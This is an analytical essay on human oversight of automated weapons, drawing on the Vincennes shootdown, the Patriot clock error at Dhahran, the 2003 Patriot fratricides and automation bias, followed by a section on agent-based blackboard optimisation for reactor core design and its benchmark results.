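On an Aegis ship in 1988, the computers combined radar readings into tracks and displayed each aircraft's course, speed and altitude, but they did not identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called identifying the type "a matter for human judgment" in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry into the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

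Standing rules guided the crew's judgement. The public version of the inquiry leaves its section on these rules blank, but it describes an operator applying one of them by labelling the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast. To launch missiles at the airliner, an officer gave an order, the missile supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. The ship also had close-defence guns with an automatic mode, and one of them was in that mode on the day, with a "hold fire" setting on.

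Patriot is more automated. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of studying the system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

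One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence system. Safeguard was meant to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. Hawley and his colleagues found its rules too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

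Ballistic missiles changed that practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scuds were too fast for Patriot operators to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mainly criticises this mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer an engagement without stopping it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A missile from the *Vincennes* hit the airliner just over seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it. About 290 people were on board.

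Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's reports with the ship's data tapes:

| | Recorded on the tapes | Reported by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian code 6760 throughout the flight | A military code, 1100, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude near the time of launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
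| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. Ships identify aircraft by sending a coded radio signal, and a device on the aircraft replies. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area his equipment was listening to did not automatically follow the track. For almost 90 seconds it kept collecting replies from around the airport. Weather conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The ship's main computers never linked a military code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the large display.

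The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The tapes show a continuous climb, and the altitudes the captain heard were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. After that, the petty officer relaying track information began calling out falling altitudes. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or swapped the two numbers on his screen. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so a series of ranges would have sounded like a descent. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

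Doctors who advised the inquiry described "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. The doctors' explanation is plausible, but they reached the Gulf after the formal hearings had ended, and nobody could test it.

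The captain's adviser on air defence could have caught the mistake. His screen showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed the reports of a descent to the captain without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of the men who had made the reports. The captain's large displays could not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Operators on a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that it was an airliner and say they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

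The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers. The reviewers were American officers assessing an American ship, and they cleared its crew of culpable conduct, so their views on blame warrant more caution than the tapes, which agree with what the *Sides* observed.

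Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large displays, and asked the Navy to find a way for the identification equipment to follow the selected track. He also recommended training crews with simulated airliners near simulated attackers, and giving a stronger role to the officer coordinating the ship's air defence. The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations, as amended by Crist and Crowe, and sent them to the Navy for action. The US command in the Gulf had already revised the original radio warnings, which had not made clear to pilots which aircraft a ship was addressing.

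### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 other people. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there had not fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to a rounding error in how the software measured time.

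After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot calculates where the missile should appear next and examines only that region of the sky, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The computer calculates the gate's position from the missile's velocity and the time.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third. Patriot's computer kept only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

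The battery had been running for about 100 hours. At ten ticks a second, that is

$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 = 3{,}600{,}000 \text{ ticks},$$

and the accumulated error is

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the gate would move from the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
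|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The table assumes a target moving at about 2 kilometres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours closer to 575 metres. Either distance is far too large for Patriot to track the missile, because it loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half its width, which happens after about 20 hours.

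The designers had not expected anyone to run the system for so long. They had built Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, and it was supposed to move after a few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in place. Restarting the computer took no more than 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their batteries, but American commanders had decided against them for fear that they might shut the system down. Army officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February, but did not work out how long a battery could run before it failed. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant,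 because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The crew's power to stop a shot did not help at Dhahran, because the system never presented one. The corrected software compensated for the clock error, and the Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times did not cause other problems. Parnas had warned in 1985 that programmers build their assumptions about the enemy into missile defence software, but the mistaken assumption at Dhahran was about how users would operate the system.

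### The two aircraft of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The other two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

Patriot's rules classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The classification was decisive because Patriot had no general air defence task in that war, so shooting down aircraft was not part of the battery's job. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but the rules of engagement also permitted the crew to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

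The Defense Science Board found that the coded signals meant to identify friendly aircraft worked "very poorly", as they had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships shared too little information, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode,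 so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own radar, which it uses for the last part of its flight, picked up the F/A-18.

Because of the new precaution, an order to prepare had become an order to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, and doubts that the crew ever knew they had hit an aircraft. Hawley's earlier report and the Defense Science Board both describe the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. If Hawley's later account is right, the crew were looking at a false track that did not correspond to any aircraft, and checking the F/A-18's identity would not have helped unless someone had connected it with that track.

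Neither crew had long to think. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training had not prepared crews for such moments. Officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had declined, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

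### Four different failures

The cases involve at least four kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Example | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The clock error at Dhahran, the false track in 2003 | Endurance tests, or a second sensor |
| Wrong rules | Rules that classified a Tornado as a missile | Tests with friendly aircraft on realistic flight paths |
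| Misreading | A climb reported as a descent on the *Vincennes* | Altitude on the large displays |
| Approval without checking | An adviser who passed on the descent without looking at his screen | A rule that someone must confirm any report that could trigger a launch |

Requiring human approval does not directly address any of the first three. It gives someone a chance to notice them, if that person has time and sees information from a source other than the faulty one. On the *Vincennes*, that information was on a screen in front of the adviser. Patriot crews had less to go on because, according to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. An operator who sees a missile icon can approve or stop the shot, but the icon does not show how close the computers came to classifying the target differently.

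### Automation bias and Hawley's work on Patriot crews

Automation bias is unchecked trust in a machine, which researchers had already seen in reactor operators. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes two of its effects: operators watch the system less closely, and they adopt its recommendation as their own decision. The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted one another's reports over correct data from the machine, so that case is a poor example of automation bias, although people often group it with the Patriot cases.

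The Patriot cases fit the definition much better. Vane saw an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators and asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain it. In 2004 Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and work. They traced the two shootings to decisions made years earlier.

Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out whether people could do those tasks or how to train them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn about it in training. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army taught crews a style that Hawley summarises as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained largely on drills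 they could complete without judging whether the system was right, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Trusting Patriot was risky in that war because the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the system faced only nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that, with about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

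It is hard for operators to learn from experience which engagements to reject. An operator who approved all 11 engagements in 2003 would have been right nine times, and most crews never saw a mistake.

Hawley studied two shootings after the fact and had no comparison group of crews with better training or a different attitude to the machine. His work therefore cannot show how much automation bias contributed, or whether another crew would have held fire. However, he had written a paper for the Army's air defence community in 1992 on the likely effects of automation, and an investigator who read it after the 2003 shootings told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley says researchers can foresee the kinds of mistakes that people will make with such systems, but not when or how often.

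Hawley has become more pessimistic about supervision as a safeguard. People find it very hard to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and they lose the skills and awareness of events they need to step in. More automation can therefore require more training, because operators have to understand how the system reaches its conclusions to know which ones to doubt. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. US forces had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, a forerunner of the later US directive on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

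He recommended that soldiers, rather than the automated system, make the final decision to fire, and that the Army train more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and for training with confusing situations that crews were not told about in advance. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It added oversight to the chain of command for engagements, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. In 2017, though, he wrote that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still left these jobs too soon to become expert, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

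### What slower approval costs

There are two good objections to the demand for more human control. People also make fatal mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and extra time to decide helps only if somebody uses it to check the data. The captain of the *Vincennes* first planned to fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away. He waited, and during the delay he received false reports that it was descending.

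The second reply is that a defender may not have time to wait. A Scud covers about 50 kilometres in 30 seconds at the speed GAO gives. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot in the theatre, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often allow too little time for such a request, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

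The two shootings killed three airmen, while the single Scud at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers. If a slower procedure had saved all three airmen but let one missile hit a full barracks, more people would have died. Most missiles that get through do less damage than that, so whether a delay would save lives overall depends on what the missiles are likely to hit and how many interceptions it would prevent.

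How much automation is needed also depends on the kind of attack. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic system, and Hawley agrees that operators who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed. In 2003 the missiles came in small numbers, with thousands of friendly flights for each one. Crews still had little time to respond, but a crew that faced one missile at a time could give it full attention. Patriot's automatic mode gave crews almost the same choice in both situations, which was to let the system fire or stop it.

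## Agents and a blackboard in reactor core design, 2004 to 2026

Engineers who design a reactor core have much more time to check a computer's proposal than a Patriot crew does. But there are far too many possible cores to examine them all, and a computer may need minutes, hours or days to simulate each one.

A pressurised water reactor holds from about 100 to more than 200 *fuel assemblies*, bundles of fuel rods that go in and out as single pieces. At each refuelling, about a third of them are fresh and the rest have already been in the core. Seurin and Shirvan (2024) explain in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Pressurized Water Reactor Optimization* that the designer has to choose the fresh assemblies and place every assembly, fresh or used. Engineers call the result a *loading pattern*.

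Designers cannot rate the positions one at a time, because a fresh assembly also raises the power of its neighbours. Fresh fuel near the centre makes good use of its neutrons but can overheat a few rods, while placing it at the edge spreads the power more evenly but lets more neutrons escape. Seurin and Shirvan (2024), in *Surpassing legacy approaches to PWR core reload optimization with single-objective Reinforcement learning*, count about 10²⁹ possible patterns for a reactor with 193 assemblies, even after making each eighth of the core a mirror image of the next and ruling out arrangements that experts avoid. A computer trying one pattern a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to try them all.

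Evaluating a core design usually takes longer than a second, because the physics code has to calculate the neutrons and the heat throughout the core, and repeat the calculation as the fuel burns. *Techno-economic optimization of a heat-pipe microreactor, part II* (Seurin and Price, 2026) reports that each design of a small reactor cooled by heat pipes took 40 to 168 hours of computing. Engineers therefore try to learn as much as possible from each trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the usual mixture of physics codes, engineering judgement, rules of thumb and optimisation algorithms. It also describes training a fast statistical model, called a *surrogate model*, to imitate the slow code.

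### Thirty layouts that copy and avoid one another

In a boiling water reactor, the designer must also plan how far to insert the control rods, which absorb neutrons, at each stage of the cycle. The rod plan depends on the loading pattern. Kobayashi, an engineer at TEPCO Systems in Tokyo, had automated both tasks with a *genetic algorithm*, a method that combines and alters a population of candidate designs to produce new ones over many generations. For each loading pattern, a second stage looked for rod positions that would keep the chain reaction steady at six points in the cycle.

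Kobayashi and Aiyoshi (2004), in *Automatic Core Design Using Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the first stage with 30 agents. Each agent holds a complete loading pattern for the 115 positions in one eighth of the core. An agent copies a neighbour's pattern for one generation, then moves away from its neighbour's pattern for the next nine by changing four assemblies at a time. Copying concentrates the search around good patterns, and moving away stops all 30 from becoming alike. An agent can accept a slightly worse pattern, up to a fixed threshold, so it does not get stuck at the first good one.

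The agents also learn which assemblies go well next to each other. For each pairing at each position, the program keeps a score $Q$, which it updates by a standard method called Q-learning:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r + 0.9\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q)$$

Here $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the best score available for the next position. The reward $r$ is high if the agent's whole pattern is better than the current average and close to the best one so far. If $Q$ and $Q_{\text{next}}$ are both 1 and the reward is 1.2, the score rises to 1.11. Pairings that often occur in good patterns gradually gain higher scores, so the program becomes more likely to choose them.

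Kobayashi and Aiyoshi tested three ways of choosing the neighbour on a 1,356-megawatt reactor, with ten trials of each:

| Method | Average generations to the best pattern | Range over ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier genetic algorithm | 48 | 21 to 74 |
| Agents, random neighbour | 40 | 15 to 72 |
| Agents, neighbour drawn by roulette | 33 | 13 to 60 |
| Agents, neighbour chosen by competition | 42 | 22 to 68 |

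They conclude that the agents cut design time by about 30 per cent, but only the roulette version saved that much. The other two saved 17 and 13 per cent of the generations. The ranges also overlap so much that, with only ten trials each, luck may be part of the explanation.

These agents do not form a blackboard system. They exchange patterns with neighbours instead of posting partial results to a shared store, and no control component chooses among them, because every agent takes a turn in every generation.

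### An engineer joins the search

Each generation took more than ten minutes to calculate. *Application of Interactive Evolutional Computing to Core Design* (Kobayashi, 2005) used this time to involve a skilled engineer. While the computer works, the engineer sees the best pattern of the previous generation, along with a map of how much each assembly has already burned and marks on the three places closest to a limit. The engineer swaps two assemblies on the screen, and the altered pattern replaces the worst one in the current generation, where it is then scored against the others.

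Without the engineer, the agents needed 35 generations on average. When the engineer made one swap per generation for the first ten generations, the average fell to 27, and two swaps per generation reduced it to 25. Extending the single swaps to 15 generations gave 26. When the engineer could swap only assemblies that had spent one cycle in the core, the average was 30. These are reductions of 14 to 29 per cent, although Kobayashi claims an improvement of more than 30 per cent.

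It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the engineer's skill. Replacing the worst pattern with an altered copy of the best might help even if the alteration were random, and Kobayashi reports no trial with random swaps. However, the arrangement avoids a problem that affected control room operators. If the engineer makes a bad swap, the pattern scores badly and the search loses only one candidate.

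### From generations to a blackboard

A genetic algorithm normally has to finish one generation before starting the next, so if one simulation takes much longer than the rest, the other processors sit idle. *Towards an Agent-Based Blackboard System for Reactor Design Optimization* (Stewart, Palmer and Bays, 2021) proposed avoiding this with agents that work independently and share results on a blackboard, so each can build on a good design as soon as it appears.

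They tried the idea on a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The program could vary the height of the fuel, how densely the fuel filled its rods, and the share of plutonium. Its three objectives were to use little plutonium, to extract as much energy as possible from the fuel, and to limit changes over the cycle in the reactor's *reactivity*, its tendency to sustain the chain reaction. No design is best on all three, so the program looked for the *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which improving any one objective would worsen another.

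The blackboard system found the same front as NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm. This showed that the approach worked on a problem with three variables, but not that it was better than NSGA-II. Stewart, Palmer and Bays then used the system to design a core for disposing of weapons-grade plutonium. The core would burn about 17.5 kilograms a year and turn another 195 kilograms into material that is no longer weapons-grade.

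### How MABS works

A year later, *An agent-based blackboard system for multi-objective optimization* (Stewart, Palmer and Bays, 2022) described MABS in full. Its blackboard has three levels. The *data level* holds every design the system has simulated, with its variables, objectives and constraints. The *viable design level* lists the designs that satisfy all the limits, and the *Pareto front level* lists the best of those. The first two levels each have a "new" and an "old" panel, so no agent has to process the same entry twice.

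Search agents find designs and simulate them. There are six types:

- The stochastic agent picks each variable at random.
- The Latin hypercube agent spreads a set of samples evenly over the whole range of possible designs.
- The neighbourhood search agent makes small changes to a design already on the board.
- The hill-climbing agent repeats such changes as long as they bring an improvement.
- The genetic algorithm agent combines existing designs and mutates them.
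- The last type runs NSGA-II from a public software library.

Reader agents sort the results. The data reader moves designs that satisfy the limits up to the viable level. The promoter compares viable designs with the Pareto front and moves the good ones up another level. The maintainer removes designs that a newer one beats. A fourth reader carries results between blackboards when engineers have split a large problem into smaller ones.

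The agents never send messages to one another. They communicate only with the *blackboard agent*, which stores the board and also decides who works next, in a loop:

1. The blackboard agent sends a trigger message to every other agent.
2. Each agent that is free answers with a *trigger value*, a number that indicates how much it can contribute. Zero means that it can do nothing at the moment.
3. If nobody can contribute, the blackboard agent saves the board to a file, checks whether any agent has crashed and needs a restart, and asks again.
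4. Otherwise it picks the agent with the highest value, or draws at random if several are equal, and tells it to start.
5. It then returns to the first step without waiting for that agent to finish.
6. An agent with a result asks for permission to write. The blackboard agent grants it if nobody else is writing.
7. From time to time the blackboard agent checks whether to stop, for example because the system has simulated a set number of designs. If so, it shuts the agents down.

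MABS is a full blackboard system because one component chooses which module starts next. Its "agents" are knowledge sources that run in parallel as separate processes. Write permission keeps them from overwriting one another's entries. An agent may still try to improve a design that the maintainer has just removed from the front, but in an offline design tool this only wastes a simulation.

### The benchmark tests

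Stewart and colleagues compared MABS with three established algorithms, NSGA-III, AGE-MOEA and C-TAEA, on 16 engineering problems for which the true Pareto front is known. The problems include a welded beam, a gear train and the crash behaviour of a car, but none involves a reactor. Each algorithm ran 20 times on each problem and could evaluate up to 10,000 designs per run. Stewart and colleagues did not tune the settings of any of the four algorithms.

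One of the three measures was *hypervolume*, the share of the space of possible results that the front beats. Suppose an engineer wants to minimise cost and weight, each measured from 0 to 1. A design with cost 0.2 and weight 0.6 beats every result that is worse on both, and those results cover an area of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A second design with cost 0.5 and weight 0.3 raises the total to 0.47. A third, halfway between them, raises it to about 0.49.

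The other two measures are distances, for which lower values are better. *Generational distance* measures how far the designs found lie from the true front. *Inverted generational distance* starts from points on the true front and measures how far each is from the nearest design found, so it also penalises gaps. The table shows how many of the 16 problems each algorithm won outright:

| Measure | MABS | NSGA-III | AGE-MOEA | C-TAEA |
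|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generational distance | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Inverted generational distance | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hypervolume | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

MABS was never the worst on any measure, which matters to an engineer who does not know in advance which algorithm suits the problem. But its lead was statistically significant against all three rivals in far fewer cases, and the tables contain two apparent errors. One is in the results for inverted generational distance, where Stewart and colleagues mark MABS as significantly better than all its rivals on RE6-3-1, a water planning problem with six objectives. MABS scored about 343,000 on that problem, worse than C-TAEA at 153,000 and AGE-MOEA at 113,000. The tally of wins correctly credits the problem to AGE-MOEA, so the mark is probably a slip. Without it, MABS had a significant lead on three problems for this measure, and the paper marks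 four for hypervolume.

One of those four is doubtful too. On RE3-4-7, a rocket injector design problem, the hypervolumes of AGE-MOEA and C-TAEA exactly match their values in the distance table, including the standard deviations. Someone seems to have copied them into the wrong table, so readers cannot check that MABS beat these two algorithms.

Part of MABS's advantage may come from keeping any number of designs on its front, while the other algorithms worked with populations of limited size. As the third design in the cost and weight example showed, filling a gap raises the hypervolume even if the new design is no better than its neighbours. Stewart and colleagues give the unlimited front as one reason for the good results. It helps an engineer who wants many options, but it does not show that MABS searches better.

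### When the agents save time

Stewart and colleagues then measured speed on one problem by making the program wait 0, 30 or 300 seconds for each evaluation. With no wait, NSGA-III was always faster. MABS spent 110 to 275 seconds starting agents, writing files and shutting down. Adding agents soon stopped helping, because they finished their work before the blackboard agent was ready to send them more. Thirty years earlier, McManus had identified the single control component as a bottleneck for parallel blackboards. Stewart and colleagues conclude that MABS will never be as efficient as NSGA-III with a fast surrogate model.

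At 300 seconds, the control component had plenty of time between results. Doubling the number of agents roughly halved the running time, and MABS could finish well before NSGA-III. It was fastest when its search agents also started subagents to simulate several designs at once.

In this comparison, MABS could use more processors than NSGA-III. NSGA-III could simulate at most 120 designs at a time, the size of its larger population. MABS had up to 96 search agents, many of which could start dozens of simulations each. Much of MABS's advantage therefore came from running more simulations at once.

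The test also left out variation in run time, a condition under which agents should do well. Every evaluation took exactly the same time, so NSGA-III never had to wait for a slow one. In real simulations, run times vary. If 29 designs in a generation take 40 hours each and one takes 168 hours, as some did in the microreactor study, 29 processors stand idle for 128 hours. Agents that work independently could use that time.

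Engineers can also save time by stopping the search early. On the same problem, Stewart and colleagues set MABS to stop once the hypervolume was barely growing. It then needed 1,500 to 2,500 evaluations instead of 10,000, but reached only 75 to 80 per cent of the full run's hypervolume. A stricter stopping rule raised this to 85 to 90 per cent but saved less time.

### Thirteen positions in a test reactor

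The nuclear application was a proposed 300-megawatt sodium-cooled test reactor, in which researchers would expose new fuels and metals to neutrons. Its core has 69 fuel assemblies and 13 positions for experiments. Each position can hold a plutonium-rich fuel experiment, a uranium-rich one, or a steel one. A position without an experiment holds sodium or a reflector. Stewart and colleagues call the plutonium-rich experiments "fissile" and the uranium-rich ones "fertile". MABS had to maximise the number of experiments of each type, and the total number, within the limits.

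With four options for each of 13 positions, there are 4¹³, or about 67 million, possible layouts. One simulation took about 20 minutes, and 12 search agents could each run one at a time, so simulating every layout would take more than 200 years. MABS stopped after simulating 1,000 layouts, about one in every 67,000. That would take about 28 hours if all the agents were busy throughout.

More than 200 layouts reached the Pareto front, and most of them filled all 13 positions. None of the layouts had more than six fissile experiments, and nearly all of those experiments were near the edge of the core, where they add less reactivity.

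Many of the 200 layouts on the front must hold the same experiments in different places, because the objectives only count experiments. For any given number of fissile and steel experiments, only the layouts with the most fertile ones can stay on the front. With at most six fissile experiments, there are 77 possible pairs of fissile and steel counts, so the front can contain at most 77 different combinations of experiments. The objectives treat layouts with the same counts as equal, although one may be much closer to a safety limit than another.

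The front is probably also incomplete. On the benchmark with seven variables, stopping after 1,500 to 2,500 evaluations missed a substantial part of its front, and this problem has 13 variables. The two problems are too different to estimate how much is missing here.

In a second run, MABS could also replace 20 of the fresh fuel assemblies with experiments, which made 33 positions available and allowed about 7 × 10¹⁹ layouts. MABS started from the blackboard saved in the first run, so it could reuse that run's simulations. The core could now hold up to 12 fissile experiments.

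### Three constraints and what they omit

A layout had to satisfy three constraints:

- The reactor must run for more than 365 days at full power before refuelling. The core without experiments has a 400-day cycle.
- The highest heat output along a fuel rod must lie between 25 and 40 kilowatts per metre.
- At the start of the cycle, the control rods must hold the chain reaction steady when they are between 10 and 90 centimetres into the core. The fuel is about 102 centimetres tall, so rods that already sit deeper than 90 centimetres have little further to go.

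Stewart and colleagues calculated the heat output of only the six assemblies in the ring around the centre. That is a sensible choice for an ordinary core, where power usually peaks near the middle. But MABS put most of the fissile experiments near the edge, where they could raise the power of neighbouring fuel outside those six assemblies. The constraint also didn't cover heat in the experiments themselves, although the fissile ones were 60 per cent plutonium by weight.

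A safety analysis would need the heat output of every assembly, including the experiments. It would also need the *shutdown margin*, which is how far the rods can push the reactor below the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, normally with the most effective rod stuck outside the core. The limit on rod position is only a rough substitute for this margin. The chain reaction must also weaken as the reactor heats up. Seurin and Price calculated this effect for their microreactor and set a limit on its shutdown margin, but MABS constrained neither.

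The analysts would then have to simulate accidents, such as a pump failure, an accidental rod withdrawal or a melting experiment, and check the temperatures of the fuel, its cladding and the sodium. Some layouts on the front might fail these tests. Others that MABS rejected might pass them, since the 365-day limit concerns operation more than safety. Stewart and colleagues describe their three constraints as basic, and it is reasonable to use a few quick checks to narrow the field before a safety analysis.

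### How noise favours designs near a limit

The physics code in the test reactor study uses the *Monte Carlo* method, which follows a large random sample of neutrons, so its results have a margin of error. For the core without experiments, Stewart and colleagues give a reactivity at the end of the cycle of 1,350 pcm (hundred-thousandths), with a margin of 75 pcm at three standard deviations. They do not mention allowing for this margin when applying the constraints.

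Reactivity fell from 3,772 to 1,350 pcm over 400 days, or about 6 pcm a day, so one standard deviation of 25 pcm is equivalent to about 4 days of cycle length. If the noise is similar in a core with experiments, a layout that would really run for 361 days has a 16 per cent chance of appearing to reach 365.

The more layouts a search tries, the more likely at least one such error becomes. If it tries ten different layouts that would all run for 361 days, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one passes. An error can also remove a good design. Suppose a layout with 12 experiments satisfies the limits comfortably, and another with the same 12 plus a steel experiment passes only by luck. The maintainer removes the first from the front because the second has more experiments. The search agents then look for further designs around the second, which should have failed.

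This is a particular risk when the best designs lie close to the limits. In the second run, layouts with few fissile experiments approached the 365-day minimum, while those with 12 approached the maximum rod depth. A cycle 4 days too short would do little harm, but the same kind of error in a heat limit could damage fuel.

One remedy is to tighten the limit during the search. If MABS had required 377 days, three standard deviations more than 365, a layout that actually ran for less than 365 days would pass at most about once in 740 simulations, but the search would also reject some good designs. Another remedy is to simulate every layout on the front again with new random numbers, which would take less than six hours for 200 layouts and 12 agents. Engineers can also use the saved data level to recover designs that the maintainer removed from the front.

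### When a fast model chooses the design

Repeating a simulation does not help if the model is wrong. The microreactor study shows how far such errors can distort a search. Seurin and Price simulated 921 designs with the physics code and used 875 of the results to train surrogate models. An optimiser then used the surrogates to search for designs with cheap electricity and evenly spread power, taking 100,000 steps under each of three assumptions about the cost of the reflectors around the core.

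For each assumption, Seurin and Price picked the cheapest design and the one with the most even power, and ran both through the physics code. The shutdown margin had to be −6,700 pcm or lower, and the fuel had to last between 6 and 10.4 years. All six designs satisfied both limits according to the surrogates:

| Design | Shutdown margin: surrogate | Shutdown margin: physics code | Fuel life: surrogate | Fuel life: physics code |
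|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly reflectors, cheapest | −7,083 | −4,830 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Costly reflectors, most even | −6,786 | −6,805 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Cheap axial reflector, cheapest | −6,951 | −7,338 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Cheap axial reflector, most even | −7,627 | −5,659 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| All reflectors cheap, cheapest | −7,264 | −7,956 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| All reflectors cheap, most even | −7,862 | −6,277 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

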